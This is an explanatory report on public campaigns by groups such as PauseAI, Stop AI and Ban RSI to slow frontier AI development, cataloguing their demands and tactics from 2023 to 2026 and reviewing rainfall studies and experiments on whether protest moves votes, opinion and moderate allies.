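# Do confrontational campaigns by outside groups change AI safety policy?

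## The campaign groups, their tactics and what success would mean

Since 2023, a handful of advocacy groups have campaigned publicly to slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Their supporters have marched between company offices, signed letters, gone on hunger strike and sat in doorways. Most of them fear a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and that nobody can control, and many think it could lead to human extinction. Their main opponents are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

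Open campaigning came late to AI safety. For years, people who worried about AI risk took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and the same month the signatories of an open letter asked the whole industry to pause. The first protest group had formed by May. By the end of 2026, at least eight organisations were doing this kind of work or something close to it, with quite different aims.

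### What the groups demand and what they will do for it

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, works mostly by collecting signatures for public statements. It wrote the March 2023 letter that called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a second statement, in October 2025, the signatories went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported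 the unregulated status quo. Its president, Max Tegmark, presented this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because a person can want regulation and still want the race won.

PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants a treaty. Its plan (PauseAI, 2024) would require approval from an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for every large training run and every release. The plan uses GPT-4 as the limit and covers any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Every current flagship model is well past that limit, so the pause would now apply to the whole frontier. Narrow systems,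 such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would stay legal.

PauseAI's methods are milder than its demand. It requires its protesters to pledge nonviolence and to obey all applicable laws, which rules out most sit-ins and all blockades. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care. Their account is also a funding appeal, so its claims about the group's importance should be discounted somewhat. They report organised groups in more than 15 countries, on about $600,000 over three years. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

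Stop AI began in 2024, when two men who had met through PauseAI decided to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to shut down and destroy every general-purpose model at GPT-4's level or above and to ban such models permanently. Its compute limit would start at 10^25 operations, the same as PauseAI's, and then fall to 10^12, ten trillion times lower. Stop AI compares the lower number with the power of a 2011 IBM computer, which confuses a total quantity of computing with a speed. The proposal would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

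PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether smarter-than-human AI can ever be made safe. PauseAI would let training resume once developers can guarantee safety, though it admits they may never be able to. Stop AI thinks no experiment could establish that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe, and it would staff its proposed federal AI agency only with people who share that view. PauseAI's view supports a pause, but Stop AI's implies a permanent ban, because a pause would only postpone the problem.

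Stop AI bases its plan for achieving its goal on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that campaigns to overthrow governments very often succeeded when they drew 3.5% of the population into active peaceful protest. In the United States, that would be roughly 12 million people, while the AI safety marches of 2026 drew hundreds.

Stop the AI Race asks for much less. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) reports that its one demand in March 2026 was that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other laboratory does the same. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, is one of the group's organisers, and its event page promised a "peaceful, nonviolent march". The condition answers the usual objection that a company which pauses alone gives a rival the lead. But a chief executive could make the pledge and change nothing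 for years, because Chinese companies would also have to agree to pause, which SFist thought looked impossible.

Ban RSI takes its name from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The group wants a global ban on the practice, the activist Sydney von Arx said outside Anthropic in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Anthropic shares some of the group's concern. It conceded in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The company discussed policies to keep humans in control of the process, which would fall short of the ban the protesters want.

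Three more groups rely mainly on tactics other than marches and blockades. ControlAI, based in London, campaigns to ban superintelligence, largely by briefing politicians. The Midas Project, a watchdog that started in 2024, compares what AI companies have promised with what they do and publicises the gaps. QuitGPT, a boycott that began in early 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

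The wider anti-AI movement around these eight has other grievances. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters in New York demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for technology companies if the market collapses. Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* reports that one of the organisers was Stop Funding Billionaires, a campaign mainly worried about workers' pension money.

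The campaigns differ in their targets as well as their demands. Frontier developers can change their own conduct immediately, legislatures can bind all developers, and regulators can enforce existing law. PauseAI and ControlAI mainly want legislatures to act. The hunger strikers of 2025 instead protested outside the companies, which Transformer contrasts with the climate hunger strikes aimed at governments. Some campaigns have changed target or picked several. In a notice for a later march, published in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a bilateral treaty and warn its users. He also urged Californians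 to call their governor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

### Outsiders and confrontation

An outsider group is an advocacy organisation with no formal role in the company or public body it tries to influence. An insider has such a role, for example as an employee, executive, board member or official. A confrontational tactic is an action that harms or hinders a target without its consent, with effects ranging from embarrassment to a blocked door. All three terms depend on who the target is, and most hard cases are easier to classify once the target is clear.

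Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who gave up his job and a high salary over the direction of AI development. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* shows him speaking at the rally against recursive self-improvement on 19 November 2026. He spoke as an outsider, since the rally targeted Anthropic and he had worked for a competitor. Jacob Coxon's case is less clear because he had resigned from Anthropic only in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). He also counts as an outsider, since he gave up his formal role when he left. Both men have knowledge and probably friendships that an ordinary marcher lacks, which may make staff more likely to listen to them, but neither has a job at Anthropic or a vote in its decisions.

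An open letter signed by members of parliament mixes insider and outsider campaigning. PauseAI UK got 63 politicians to sign one criticising Google DeepMind's conduct, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a sympathetic review of the group's work. The signatories are insiders in Parliament but outsiders at the company, while PauseAI UK is an outsider to both. The letter counts as confrontational because it publicly accuses a named company. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement doesn't count, because it accuses no particular company. A ControlAI briefing doesn't either, because the politician has agreed to the meeting.

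A watchdog's legal complaint is confrontational, even when calmly worded, because the company has to answer it, pay lawyers and deal with the publicity. The pressure comes through an oversight body, an institution with authority to examine a complaint about a company and act on it. If that body shelves a confidential complaint and the company never hears of it, the company has faced no pressure and no confrontation has taken place.

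An employees' petition can do an employer a lot of harm, but the people behind it are insiders, so it is part of an outsider campaign only if an outside group set it in motion. Trazzi's march notice is close to the boundary because it invited employees of the AI companies to join. Employees who accept are still insiders, but the march is an outsider campaign because the group chose the route and the demand.

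A protest can also be confrontational when its tone is friendly. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that the Ban RSI rally was "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs carried jokes that only people close to the field would understand, and one speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then hurried back to the microphone to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. The rally still met the definition of a confrontation, because a crowd criticised a company in front of reporters on the day of its stock-market debut. Tadepalli's worry is about how much pressure the protest puts on the company. If it looks like a quarrel among insiders, he argues, outsiders have little reason to think it urgent.

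### Tactics in order of cost

Ranked by what a single action usually costs the target, the tactics run roughly like this:

1. Open letters and public accusations cost some reputation and the time it takes to reply.
2. Marches and rallies bring cameras to the door for an afternoon.
3. Hunger strikes keep the cameras there, and the cost rises with each day.
4. Formal complaints bring legal work and the risk of a fine or an order.
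5. Boycotts take revenue.
6. Blockades stop staff from getting into the building.

The order of these tactics can change with their scale. A boycott by fifty people does a company less harm than a letter from 63 politicians, and a complaint that ends in a large fine would do it more harm than a morning's blockade.

Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company, but that "coming every day, by actually being annoying" does. Callender reasoned similarly, telling reporters it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days. A hunger strike is unusual among these tactics because the protester bears nearly all of the physical harm, and the target suffers only if other people are watching.

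Stop AI's supporters do not quite agree on how a blockade is meant to work. The group's proposal claims that a small group could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by one of its organisers, argues that a small group can make trouble for the company and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would need many communities acting together. The second account is much more plausible. At the November 2026 sit-in at Anthropic's entrance, San Francisco police arrested four people at the building owner's request and gave them citations. An action on that scale can briefly disrupt a company's work, but any further effect depends on who hears about it.

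This list leaves out violence because it works through fear of injury and the organised groups reject it. Transformer reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence in any form after an activist's alleged threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in late 2025. Most groups also stay within the law.

### What would count as success

A campaigner can call a newspaper article a victory, and a critic can answer that the models kept coming. Both may be right, because they are talking about different outcomes. Seven are worth keeping apart:

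1. Attention: the press, the public or officials notice the campaign.
2. A public reply: the target responds to the demand, if only to refuse it.
3. A promise: the target says it will do what the campaign asked.
4. A promise kept: its conduct changes accordingly.
5. A binding rule: a legislature or regulator makes the conduct compulsory.
6. An enforced rule: an authority checks compliance and penalises breaches.
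7. A slowdown: more capable models arrive later than they otherwise would have.

Later outcomes can occur without the earlier ones. A legislature can pass a rule that no company ever promised to follow, and a chip shortage could slow development without any campaign. Assessing a campaign's effect on any outcome also means considering what would have happened without the campaign.

Stop the AI Race's case for its March 2026 demand shows how easily similar outcomes can be confused. On its event page, which SFist quoted, the group recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main request of its protest at DeepMind in September 2025. His statement was a public reply but not yet a promise. The group also accused Anthropic of quietly dropping an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became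 too dangerous, and a commitment that a company can withdraw is worth less than one it has kept.

Most promises in this field are voluntary commitments, which are public safety pledges that companies have no legal duty to keep. The most important set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before training, during training and before release, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Finally, they agreed to assign internal responsibility for the commitments, to explain publicly how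 they were carrying them out, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

These commitments are less strict than they sound. Each company chooses its own thresholds, considers outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and may withhold information that is commercially sensitive enough. An accusation of breach therefore often depends on how one interprets a phrase, and there is no court to decide which interpretation is right.

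Pre-deployment access, a more concrete demand, means letting an outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a model before the company releases it. The Seoul text encourages such testing but gives no government a right to it. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the politicians' letter with at least part of Google DeepMind's later decision to give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though this is a campaigner's claim about cause. Access is a modest gain compared with a pause, because access alone gives the tester no power to hold back the release, even if it finds a danger.

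An older distinction applies across all seven outcomes. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson studied 53 protest groups in the United States from 1800 to 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained the new advantages the group had fought for. Gamson called the outcome a full response if a group got both, co-optation if it got only acceptance, preemption if it got only new advantages, and collapse if it got neither.

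The mixed results are the ones to watch for with AI. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position and then asked for more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI has therefore gained some acceptance but so far no new advantage. The opposite result, preemption, could also happen. If Anthropic gave up automated AI research next year without ever speaking to Ban RSI, the group would have got what it wanted while appearing to have been ignored. Preemption is hard to assess because a company that never acknowledges the protesters leaves little evidence that they influenced its decision.

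### Campaigns from 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: PauseAI holds its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- 21 October 2023: PauseAI and its allies call protests at seven locations in six countries, in a notice headed *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*.
- November 2023: PauseAI protests outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
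- February 2024: PauseAI members gather at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, partly over military uses of its models.
- 13 May 2024: PauseAI supporters protest across thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit.
- 21 October 2024: Stop AI calls a sit-in at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office.
- February 2025: Stop AI members protest at OpenAI's headquarters and later face charges, as Morgan (2026) recounts.
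- August 2025: PauseAI UK releases the politicians' letter to Google DeepMind.
- September 2025: Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had by then left it, starts a 30-day hunger strike at Anthropic; Trazzi starts his own at Google DeepMind in London.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases its superintelligence statement.
- November 2025: an investigator serves Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena on stage for the trial of Stop AI members, and the group claims responsibility.
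- December 2025: PauseAI protests in Amsterdam to urge the Dutch government and the chip-machine maker ASML to stop supplying developers of superintelligence.
- Early 2026: QuitGPT urges users to cancel ChatGPT.
- 23 February 2026: PauseAI demonstrates at the European Parliament.
- February 2026: more than 300 people march in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, by the count in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.
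- 21 March 2026: nearly 200 people join Stop the AI Race's march to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.
- September 2026: Stop the AI Race calls a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and San Francisco's City Hall.
- 19 November 2026: Ban RSI rallies at Anthropic, Stop AI blocks the entrance, and a separate coalition protests at Nasdaq in New York.
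- November 2026: hundreds march through London with PauseAI UK.
- 2 December 2026: Callender reaches the tenth day of his hunger strike at Anthropic, as reported by Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

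## Whether protest changes public opinion and votes

The usual argument for a protest campaign is that protest draws attention to an issue, the attention changes what some people think or how they vote, and politicians respond to the change. PauseAI relies less on the second step, because it wants its marches to show politicians how many voters already care. But a crowd of 300 is weak evidence about an electorate of millions, so the AI campaigns also need to persuade more people.

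The first premise is the easiest to support. In April 2023 the British group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race. More than 400 media articles mentioned the group in a single day, and journalists invited its spokespeople to over 60 interviews. In a study for the research organisation Social Change Lab, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that people who had heard more about the protest had thought more about animal welfare in the past week. The protest plainly caused the media coverage, but the link between hearing about it and thinking about animal welfare is only a correlation.

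Attention can still go to the protesters instead of their cause, or turn people against both. The second premise therefore needs separate evidence.

### How a rainfall study works

Protests mostly happen where people already support them. If a town with a big march later votes for the marchers' party, the march may have changed votes, or the town may have been going that way anyway. Researchers can't assign marches to towns at random, but rain does something close to it by keeping people at home. A rainfall study is a natural experiment, which means that it uses chance variation to separate cause from correlation. It goes roughly like this:

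1. Pick a protest that took place in hundreds of towns on the same day.
2. For each county, compare the rain on that day with the normal rain for that place and date. The gap between them is close to random, whereas total rainfall isn't, because wet regions may differ politically from dry ones.
3. Check that unexpected rain reduced attendance.
4. Compare later votes or survey answers in the counties that got unexpected rain with those in the counties that stayed dry.
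5. Divide the difference in votes by the difference in attendance, which gives an effect per protester.
6. Run the same analysis with rain on other days, when nobody was protesting. These placebo tests should find nothing.

As a made-up example, suppose rain kept 100 people away from the average rally, and the marchers' party later got 1,200 fewer votes in the average rainy county. The estimate would be 12 votes per protester.

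The method depends on the assumption that rain on the day of the protest affected later votes only through its effect on the protest. Placebo tests are the main check on this assumption. They also help with a second problem. Neighbouring counties have similar weather, so a study of 2,758 counties has far fewer than 2,758 independent observations, and a researcher who ignores this will be too confident in the result.

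### What the natural experiments found

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where it rained that day, the Republican share of the vote in the next year's midterm elections was about 1.6 percentage points lower. They estimated that each additional protester brought the Republicans about 12.6 votes (standard error 4.2), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21.

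This is probably the best single piece of evidence that protest affects votes. Rain on protest day did not predict the 2008 results, which preceded the rallies, and almost none of the 627 other dates tested showed as large an effect. Rain reduced the Republican vote without increasing the Democratic one, which suggests that the rallies mainly got sympathisers to the polls rather than converting opponents. In surveys, strong support for the Tea Party was also 5.7 points higher where the rallies had stayed dry.

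Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares peaceful and violent protest by black Americans in the 1960s and early 1970s. He proposed that protesters put an issue into the news and that their behavior affects how journalists cover it. Peaceful protest drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, while violent protest drew attention to crime and disorder. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democrats, then the party more closely associated with civil rights, won 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the presidential vote.

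Wasow's evidence on violence is stronger than his evidence on peaceful protest, which is the part AI campaigners rely on when they cite him in support of nonviolence. He used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that the riots lowered Democratic support among white voters by about 5.6 points that November. For peaceful protest, he matched counties with similar measured characteristics, which can't rule out that protests happened in places already moving towards the Democrats.

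*Weather to Protest* (Klein Teeselink and Melios, 2021) shows how a rainfall study can go wrong. It estimated that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote by 2.7 points, but six of its nine placebo tests were statistically significant. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, a month before most of the protests, seemed to matter almost as much as rain during them. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested that a wet June often follows a wet spring, so the earlier rain may have been a proxy for the later rain. That could be right, but it is just as possible that something else about those counties explains both the weather pattern and the votes, and the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

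Two further studies had fewer problems. Larreboure and González (2021) found that female candidates did about 2.5 points better in 2018 where the weather had favoured the Women's March of January 2017. Rain alone didn't predict attendance, which fails step 3, so they used an algorithm to choose a combination of weather measures that did. This may be sound, but it makes a chance finding more likely.

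Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, by comparing places where it rained with places where it stayed dry. Between 1977 and 1993, people from the dry places were slightly more favourable to environmental spending. The overall difference of 0.9 points could have been chance, but the difference of 1.7 points among those who had been under 20 on Earth Day probably was not. Rain that day also predicted birth defects a decade later, which pollution can cause, and rain on other days did not. An effect on public health ten years after a day of demonstrations is surprising enough to need a second study, although this one did better on its placebo tests than any of the others.

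### Two reviews and where they differ

In 2022, James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab reviewed the research on protest outcomes. They were highly confident that protest movements can have significant short-term effects in North America and Western Europe. They had medium confidence that movements can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%, and low confidence about effects on policy and long-term effects.

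The team rated a claim "strong" if seven or more solid studies supported it, and "medium" if three to six did. This method favours whatever researchers have studied most, because if enough people study an ineffective tactic, some of them will find an effect by chance. Özden answered this objection by saying that the team had also looked for contrary papers, and that all five of the best voting studies had found an effect in at least some settings. This helps, but it doesn't account for studies that found nothing and were never published in a journal.

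Michael Dickens later reviewed the same literature more strictly, accepting only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. That criterion ruled out two of the five voting studies on Social Change Lab's list. He also discarded the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo tests, and added studies of the Women's March and Earth Day. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and admitted he would prefer to find that protests work.

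Dickens pooled three studies of peaceful protest and estimated a gain of 1.6 percentage points in vote share, with a standard error of 0.5. He put the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90%. The estimate is less solid than it looks, because the Earth Day figure in the pool measures attitudes, not votes. To test how unpublished null results might change the estimate, Dickens added a hypothetical study with no effect for each real one. The estimate halved to 0.8 points and was barely statistically significant. When he added Wasow's result on violent protest to the pool, the average was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so the case for protest applies only to peaceful protest.

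The reviews differ mostly about how far to trust individual studies. Dickens faulted Social Change Lab for treating the Black Lives Matter estimate as causal and for writing that Wasow's matched counties "mimic" an experiment. He was also suspicious of its use of a study of 30 European countries that found a link between protest and election results in Western Europe but not overall. Still, he agreed with nearly all of Social Change Lab's conclusions, though he thought its "strong" ratings might deserve to be "medium".

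His 2–5% range for votes was arguably too high. The largest estimate he cited for it appears to be of how much violent protest hurt the Democrats in 1968. The peaceful protests he included produced gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points, so one or two points is a more reasonable expectation for a big, peaceful, national protest.

Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Protests*, examined a database of 1.2 million protest events and noted that scholars mostly study large, successful protests. Most protests are smaller and achieve less, and researchers know much less about them.

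### Disliking the protesters and supporting the cause

The marches in these studies were mostly lawful, but some AI campaigners also block doors. The best evidence on that kind of action comes from experiments in which people read about a protest and then answer questions.

The main worry about disruptive protest is that it reduces popular support for a movement, even though it attracts publicity and puts pressure on institutions. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people who read about extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, supported the movement less than people who read about milder ones, largely because they felt they had less in common with the activists. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less.

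Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, got a different answer on that last point. They registered their hypotheses in advance and gave about 1,700 people in Germany one of three versions of a news story about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In the first, activists demonstrated in the park beside the building. In the second, they blocked the street next to it, and in the third, a driver also attacked them during the blockade. Readers rated the park protest at 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, and the two blockades at 5.9 and 5.6. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three groups.

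The design is better than most because only the obstruction changes, while the place, cause and group stay the same. However, the sample is worse than most because Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an email list, which produced a group that was two-thirds male and more left-wing than the country. They found much the same pattern when they looked separately at centre-right voters and regular drivers. Many participants also already had fixed ideas about climate activists. Of those who read about the park, 23% later recalled, wrongly, that the activists had blocked a street.

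Earlier experiments on nonviolent disruption, which Joly and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In a German study, street blockades lowered support for the protest compared with a peaceful demonstration. An American study found that civil disobedience increased support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who already accepted that people cause climate change. A third study tested news stories about rebel groups. Reports of demonstrations and hunger strikes improved readers' opinions of the groups, while reports of blockades and sit-ins made no clear difference. The hunger strike result is mildly encouraging for the hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but a rebel group fighting a government is very different from a person fasting outside a company.

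People are also poor judges of their own reactions. In October 2022, after activists threw soup at a Van Gogh, Patterson and Mann, in *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, asked 1,031 Americans how such actions affected their support for dealing with climate change. Of these, 46% said the actions lowered their support and 13% said they raised it. In an experiment within the survey, half the respondents answered a question about the dangers of fossil fuels before reading about disruptive protest, and half answered it afterwards. The two halves gave nearly the same answers. A reminder in a survey is weak exposure to protest, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a real collapse in support among 46% of the public.

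The most likely explanation is that people who are asked about their support use the question to express dislike of the protesters. Someone can think that throwing soup is stupid without changing their views on coal. Disapproval of a protest can even accompany higher support for its cause, because coverage of the protest still reminds people that the problem exists.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results on how press coverage of protest affects readers' views. The researchers collected every article they could find in the mainstream British press about disruptive environmental protest over two years, drew 100 at random with a preference for widely read ones, and showed each to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article. The share who named the environment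 as a top national problem rose from 13% to about 26%. Support for three climate policies rose by about 3 points from 47%, but the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by about 5 points from 54%.

The Grand National protest is a reason not to rely on this too much. The more people had heard about the protest, the less they agreed that society needed to change how it uses animals for entertainment. Rogers and colleagues found this effect among people who had little sympathy for the cause to start with, and the opposite effect among the most sympathetic, who were far fewer. At the same time, sign-ups and donations to Animal Rising rose sharply. A protest can therefore strengthen an organisation while setting back its cause with the general public, and a group that tracks only its membership would count such a protest as a success.

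Nobody knows how long this sort of backlash lasts, because most of the experiments measure opinions minutes after people finish reading. Vandeweerdt suggests that the effect of one article may fade or may add to the effects of others. Backlash against violence can last for months. White voters were still punishing the Democrats in November 1968 for riots that April. There is no comparable evidence that blocking a road or splashing a painting does lasting harm to the cause, and little evidence that it does lasting good.

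### Crowds of thirty and three hundred

Every natural experiment described here concerns a national movement in the United States with a very large turnout. AI protests are far smaller. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest in the city the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

If the Tea Party figure of 12.6 votes per protester applied anyway, the London march would have produced about 3,800 votes, or roughly six in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Thirty protesters would produce fewer than 400 votes nationwide.

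Even those numbers are probably too high. Tea Party supporters had an obvious party to vote for, while no major party in Britain or the United States is running on a pause in AI development. The 2009 rallies also took place in hundreds of towns at once, so each could reach local newspapers and voters. The figure is each protester's share of all the rally's effects, including the coverage and organising that followed, and a crowd of 30 may have no effect at all. Researchers couldn't check this with a rainfall study, because a march in one city provides only one observation of the weather.

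Small groups can also get noticed by doing something strange or annoying. Last Generation, a German group with few activists, became famous when its members glued themselves to roads. The activist's dilemma is therefore sharpest for the smallest groups. A large movement can make headlines by filling a city centre, but a group of thirty may have to choose between a polite protest that nobody hears about and an annoying one that people hold against it.

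Opinions on AI are also less settled than opinions on climate change. Most people already had a view on climate change before they read about a blockade, which may be why the blockade didn't change it. Many have no firm view on superintelligence, so a protest could sway them more easily. Some may first hear of the subject through news that activists stopped staff from getting to work. The climate experiments can't show whether this would help or hurt.

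### Which AI harms move people to act

Researchers have tested arguments about AI more directly than they have tested AI protest. In early 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, testing arguments about 11 harms and measuring how willing people were to act on each. Its staff described the trial in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). On the trial's mobilisation index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the 11. The same article, republished by Truthout as *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, reports that anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

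The scores are points on an index, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants did sign a real petition for AI regulation. During the trial, a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok may also have influenced the results, as participants' written answers showed a burst of anger about child safety.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar conclusion about extinction messages by another method. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

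Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test doesn't distinguish between them. The test also only compares messages with one another, so a message about extinction could finish last and still persuade more people than no message would. With only three messages per theme, one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

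Jobs ranked first in the American study but well below the environment in the British one. The American study didn't test an environmental message, which may explain part of the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs tend to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely as a political matter, so worrying about job loss may not make people willing to campaign against it.

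Extinction may be a weak message partly because campaigners describe it abstractly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only hypothetical story tested, and it beat real ones from the news. Talking about catastrophe also doesn't seem to distract people from other concerns. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

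PauseAI, Stop AI and Ban RSI could attract more people by shifting their message to water, electricity and children, but they may end up with a movement that wants something else. In a Gallup poll that Waging Nonviolence cites, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. People who join a campaign over a data centre's water use want the water problem solved. A company could satisfy them by building somewhere else or cooling its chips differently, and go on training the same models.

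Recruitment also depends on whether people think protest is worthwhile, and in Britain 73% think it rarely or never makes a difference. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. Only the message that used examples to argue that protest works changed what people did. It raised the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP by 2 percentage points. The gain is small, and Social Change Lab, which ran the trial, has an interest in protest, but clicks are better evidence than stated intentions.

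None of these trials exposed anyone to an AI protest. Social Change Lab wrote in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, when seeking money for its message tests, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. Its trials have since filled part of that gap, but no published experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to a blockade, a hunger strike or even an ordinary march against an AI company. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, because Vandeweerdt's method needs only real news articles and a few thousand readers, and there are already articles about the sit-ins and hunger strikes in San Francisco.

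## How radical groups affect the moderate groups beside them

Most experiments on disruptive protest measure how it affects the protesters' own standing or their cause. A blockade can also change how people see other groups in the same movement that took no part in it. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups that a more radical group causes, positive if they gain support and negative if they lose it. The direction matters a lot for AI safety, because the organisations that brief legislators can't control who stages a sit-in at Anthropic's entrance.

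The American sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in a 1984 study of the money that major black civil rights organisations received from outside donors during the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab's summary, white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP when more radical ones were active beside them, and the donations showed no sign of the white backlash that many people remember. The more radical organisations included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was radical compared with the NAACP, a group that did much of its work in court, but moderate compared with the Black Panthers.

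Donations are in one way a better measure than survey answers, because giving costs money. But Haines studied a single movement and had no comparison case. White donors may have given more because they wanted an alternative to the radicals, which would be a flank effect, or simply because civil rights was in the news every day. Donors are also a small and unusual part of the public.

### Contrast and contamination

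Two opposing mechanisms could produce a flank effect. One is contrast, in which people judge a group by comparing it with the groups around it. An organisation that writes policy briefings looks reasonable beside one that blocks roads, so people identify more with it and support it more. The other is contamination, in which people treat the groups as one and blame the moderates for what the radicals do. The authorities can also respond to a radical group by cracking down on the whole movement.

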